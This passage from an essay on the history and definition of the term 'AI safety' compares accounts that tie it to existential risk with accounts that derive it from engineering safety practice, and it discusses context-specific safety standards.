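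The two histories disagree about whether self-driving cars were an original concern or a later addition. In Krueger's account, researchers included them later to make the subject respectable. Fearnley and Habli treat them as a nearly perfect example of the original idea, a machine that might physically injure someone, and the other concerns as later additions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report on regulating AI, which they cite, listed both self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidental harms. An engineer in 1990 would have recognised the crashes as a safety problem, but probably not the hiring algorithms.

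Existential risk looks less like horizontal creep than injustice does, because extinction would kill people, and death is the clearest harm in the engineers' own definition. Fearnley and Habli argue that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy and of people's ability to create something of value, which no safety standard considers. That is true of some versions of the worry, but the version in which a machine kills everybody fits the old definition. Such an extinction would be far more severe than a car crash, and its likelihood is much harder to estimate, but the harm is of the same kind.

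The larger weakness in Fearnley and Habli's argument is the dates of their sources. To show that the meaning of "AI safety" had spread, they would need early texts in which the phrase referred only to physical harm. The AI texts they cite as evidence of creep come almost entirely from 2020 onwards, and their starting point is a definition of safety in general. They acknowledge in a note that part of the change they describe is the move from safety in general to AI safety in particular. The earliest plain uses of "AI safety" in the dated record include the 2015 CSER notice, where the phrase already meant work on superintelligence.

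Their account fits the other additions much better. In 2016 the White House discussed bail and sentencing under fairness and used "safety" for machines that act in the physical world. By 2023 the British government's definition of AI safety included psychological and economic harm, and a year later critics complained that the phrase covered biased algorithms as well as extinction. This is the kind of widening that Haslam described, and the dates of the documents fit it.

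### How far the histories conflict

The two histories are partly about different things. Krueger explains why a group of people began to call their work "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli explain how the idea of safety changed when people took it from power stations and aircraft and applied it to AI. The idea is much older than the phrase. Fearnley and Habli trace their definition to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), among other sources, and an international guide of 1999 already defined safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Krueger's account of the name can therefore be right even though nobody at MIRI invented the concept.

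Together, these sources suggest that engineers had a settled idea of safety and applied it to cars long before cars drove themselves. People who feared superintelligence appear to have taken over the word between about 2013 and 2015, partly because it sounded sober. The broader label then seems to have attracted researchers on robustness, some of whom worked on driving, and later researchers on bias and mental health. On this reading, the existential meaning of "AI safety" came before the car meaning in the surviving sources, though the car meaning draws on the older concept of safety.

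One disagreement remains, over whether AI safety *research* grew out of engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that it did, as an organic evolution of earlier work on technological safety. The most common risk in the 383 papers they reviewed was "noise and outliers", such as mislabelled or corrupted data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes a handful of papers about existential risk. They also sorted the terms in the papers into four clusters and found a parallel for each in older fields, such as control theory for the safe training of agents and reliability engineering for robust classifiers.

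Two features of their method limit what this can prove. They searched for words beginning with "robust", so they were almost certain to find many papers on robustness, whether or not the researchers saw their work as AI safety. They also left out the online forums where MIRI and its allies did most of their writing, as they acknowledge. Moreover, a resemblance between two fields doesn't show that one came from the other. Engineers and machine learning researchers could have independently arrived at testing under bad conditions because it is the obvious thing to do.

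Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's result does show, more narrowly, that by 2023 there was a great deal of peer-reviewed work on making AI reliable that didn't need fear of extinction to motivate it. They concede that people commonly present the link with existential risk as a defining feature of the field, but object that this reputation doesn't match the published research.

### The case for the engineers' definition

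Some of these writers also want to change how people use the term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue against defining AI safety by existential risk because doing so could drive away researchers who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the subject is only about doomsday, and cause people who doubt the doomsday predictions to oppose all safety measures. They would keep existential risk within a broader field that draws on established engineering practice.

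Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name two conceptions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", it is mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems. Under the "Safety Conception", it covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including a paper on a car's brakes in fog if software controls the brakes. They point out that a single Wikipedia article uses both, defining AI safety by accidents and misuse generally and then adding that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. They also read Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as using "AGI safety" to signal that he means the catastrophic kind. If they are right, Ngo did not expect "AI safety" alone to convey that meaning, which is weak evidence that the phrase still had a broader meaning among his readers in 2020.

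People who work on safety-critical systems make a stricter argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI, says that definitions of safety in AI seldom overlap with those in safety-critical fields and sometimes contradict them. It argues that safety depends on context, so there is no accepted way to show that a system is safe "in general". It warns that a loose definition lets developers call a system safe when it would fail the standards that weapons and other defence systems normally have to meet. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, is concerned with open AI models and takes a similar position. It says that somebody has to define a use and set a threshold of acceptable risk for each sector before judging whether a system is safe.

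This rule would make the self-driving car a central case again, because the car has a defined use. It would be harder to apply to the general-purpose models that made the phrase famous, because they have no single use. An engineer who followed the rule strictly could call such a model safe for a particular task, such as drafting letters or reading scans, but not safe in general. Developers would find that inconvenient, but it may be correct.

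Catastrophic risk raises the different problem of who decides how much of it is tolerable. Drivers, regulators and insurers have in effect accepted a certain rate of road deaths, but there is no similar agreement about the risk of extinction.
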